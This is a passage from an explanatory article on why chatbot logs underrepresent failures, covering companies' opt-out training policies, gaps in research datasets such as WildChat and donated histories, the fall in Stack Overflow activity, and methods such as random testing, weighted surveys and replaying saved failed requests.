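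Other people use a service without letting the company train on their chats. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, so people have to opt out to exclude theirs. News of a leak, or a guide such as EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), could prompt many people to do so at once. The training data would then change even if nobody used the chatbot differently.

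People with sensitive questions have the most reason to opt out. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, 35% of conversations contained personal information, and health was the most common topic. If people who ask about their health opt out more often, a developer's training data will underrepresent failures on medical questions.

Rating a reply can override a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists material that users send through its thumbs buttons. Google's privacy notice, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, makes the same exception for feedback. People who have opted out therefore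 enter the training data mainly through conversations they rate. If they click only when they are annoyed, almost all the conversations the company gets from them will be failures.

The main rules for consumer accounts are:

| Service | Default or setting | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI trains on chats unless the user opts out | An opt-out covers new conversations only; temporary chats stay out of training |
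| Claude | Anthropic trains on chats if the user's setting allows it | It may also use chats flagged for safety review, including to train safety models |
| Gemini | Google trains on chats while "Keep Activity" is on | The setting does not stop Google from making anonymised data from chats |
| Copilot | Microsoft trains on chats unless the user opts out | It keeps the conversation history for 18 months, though users can delete it sooner |

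The rule about anonymised data comes from a May notice by Google (2026), and the Copilot rules come from Microsoft's page on privacy controls.

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its policy on using chats for training. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) presents the change as giving users a choice, and existing users had to choose by 8 October to continue using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, whereas the new terms allow it unless they turn the setting off. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default matters because many people never change a setting, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

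By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its developer interface, and OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* adds its education plan to the list. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude its commercial, government and education services. Someone who uses ChatGPT through an employer may run into quite different failures from someone planning a holiday, and the training data will contain fewer of the workplace failures.

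Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* justifies training on consumers' chats partly by their breadth and diversity, including colloquial phrases and local references. That is a good reason to want such data, but a large collection can still leave out particular groups.

### What outside researchers can see

Researchers outside the companies have even less to work with. They obtain chats in several ways, each of which leaves out different people.

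| Source of the data | Main gaps | Whether others can check the results |
|---|---|---|
| A company analyses the logs it collects by default | People who left or never joined | Usually only from published totals |
| Users agree in advance to share their chats | People who want privacy, and questions they would not ask in public | Yes, if the collection is public |
| Users request their own history and donate it | Light users, and people unwilling to donate | Only if the researchers can share the donations |
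| An outsider works inside a company or receives totals from it | The same people as in the company's own analysis | Rarely, because the chats stay private |

WildChat, the best-known collection of chats that users agreed to share, overrepresents heavy users. Karnam and colleagues argue that people may also behave differently because they know that others will read what they type. Another collection, ShareGPT, contains single conversations that users chose to publish, so it is a poor guide to failures that people found boring or embarrassing.

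Donated histories largely avoid this problem because people wrote most of the messages before they heard of the study. Participants obtain their histories under Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Karnam and colleagues paid each participant $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for other material, such as their ratings of replies. The donated conversations were longer than WildChat's, averaging 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for a sample of WildChat's most active users.

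The sample is narrow because only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users had been active enough to qualify. Karnam and colleagues also promised not to share the histories and to delete them within three years of finishing the project, which protects the donors but prevents others from checking the analysis.

Working inside a company gives access to far more users. Hicke and Tomlinson could study Copilot because Hicke, a researcher at Cornell, was an intern at Microsoft. They published only figures that covered more than 200 users and could not release the conversations. They repeated the analysis on WildChat partly so that others could inspect their methods. Few researchers can get such an internship, and a company can decide which questions they study.

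### Questions that used to be public

Before chatbots, many people took difficult questions to public forums, where anyone could see which ones went unanswered. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on the site fell by 25% relative to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time, and similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT.

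That comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall, though the researchers could not follow individual questions into private chats. Posts by experienced and inexperienced users fell by similar amounts, and the votes posts received did not change significantly, so the missing questions were not just beginners' questions or duplicates.

The shift may be smaller where people want company as well as answers. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow but none in comparable Reddit communities.

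When someone asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it publicly, only the company that runs the chatbot has a record of it. Other developers and the next person with the same problem cannot find the failure.

Public archives also leave out deleted questions. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on online questions, lost about 21% of its intended sample because questions were deleted before the follow-up. Unanswered questions were more likely to be deleted, so anyone who collected only the surviving ones would overestimate how often people got an answer. Deletion could distort chat logs in the same way if people delete their failed conversations, since Anthropic does not use deleted chats for future training.

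### Ways to recover what is missing

Developers can track new users separately, because newcomers have not yet learned what to avoid. In the version of the illustrative model with new users, newcomers make 10 requests about topic A every week, and eight fail. Newcomers' requests hold steady while the topic's total shrinks, so the developer can see that people still want the topic. The developer has to look at each newcomer's first few conversations, because habits form quickly. Newcomers also bring expectations from other chatbots, and the mix of newcomers can change from month to month, as Copilot's did.

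A developer can ask the system 50 random test questions about each topic every week, regardless of what users ask. The system would fail about 40 of the questions on topic A and about 10 of those on topic B, even after most users had given up on A. But the test measures only the failure rate, so the developer still has to estimate how many people want answers about each topic. A random sample from last month's log would contain little about topic A, so the library could instead draw test questions from its help pages, the questions people ask at the desk and the log from the assistant's first week.

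Surveys of people who left can reveal reasons that no log contains, such as a better rival or worries about privacy, but those who reply may not be typical. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes raking, which gives more weight to replies from under-represented groups.

Suppose 80% of the people who left were light users and 20% were heavy users, but 40 of the 100 replies came from light users. If 10 of those 40 and 30 of the 60 heavy users said they left because of wrong answers, the raw figure is 40%. Weighting each group by its true share lowers it to 30%. Weighting does not correct the bias that arises if angry people in both groups were more likely to reply.

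Written comments can also mislead. In one of the surveys the paper analyses, many users who were satisfied overall left negative comments, probably because they hoped to get a particular fault fixed.

A developer can save the failed requests from week one and run them again later, as TQA's developers did. In week four, topic A's 80 saved requests would still fail, which would show that the improvement in the log was only apparent. After a repair, rerunning them would also give a fairer estimate of the repair's value than the 17 failures left in the log. But the saved requests cover only what people asked in week one, in wording that suited the old system.

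A developer also cannot replay requests that the company has deleted. Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. A replay of last year's failures would therefore leave out users who did not allow training.

Of the four methods, random test questions and replays best show whether the system has improved, because users leaving doesn't affect the results. Neither shows whether those users would come back. The library could test this by telling a random half of the people whose e-reader questions had failed that the assistant can now answer them. If more people in that half than in the other asked about e-readers again, the difference would give a rough estimate of the demand that had disappeared from the log.

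That message would not reach people who have never used the assistant. To learn what they ask, the library could have its desk staff write down every question for a week, including calls like Marta's.
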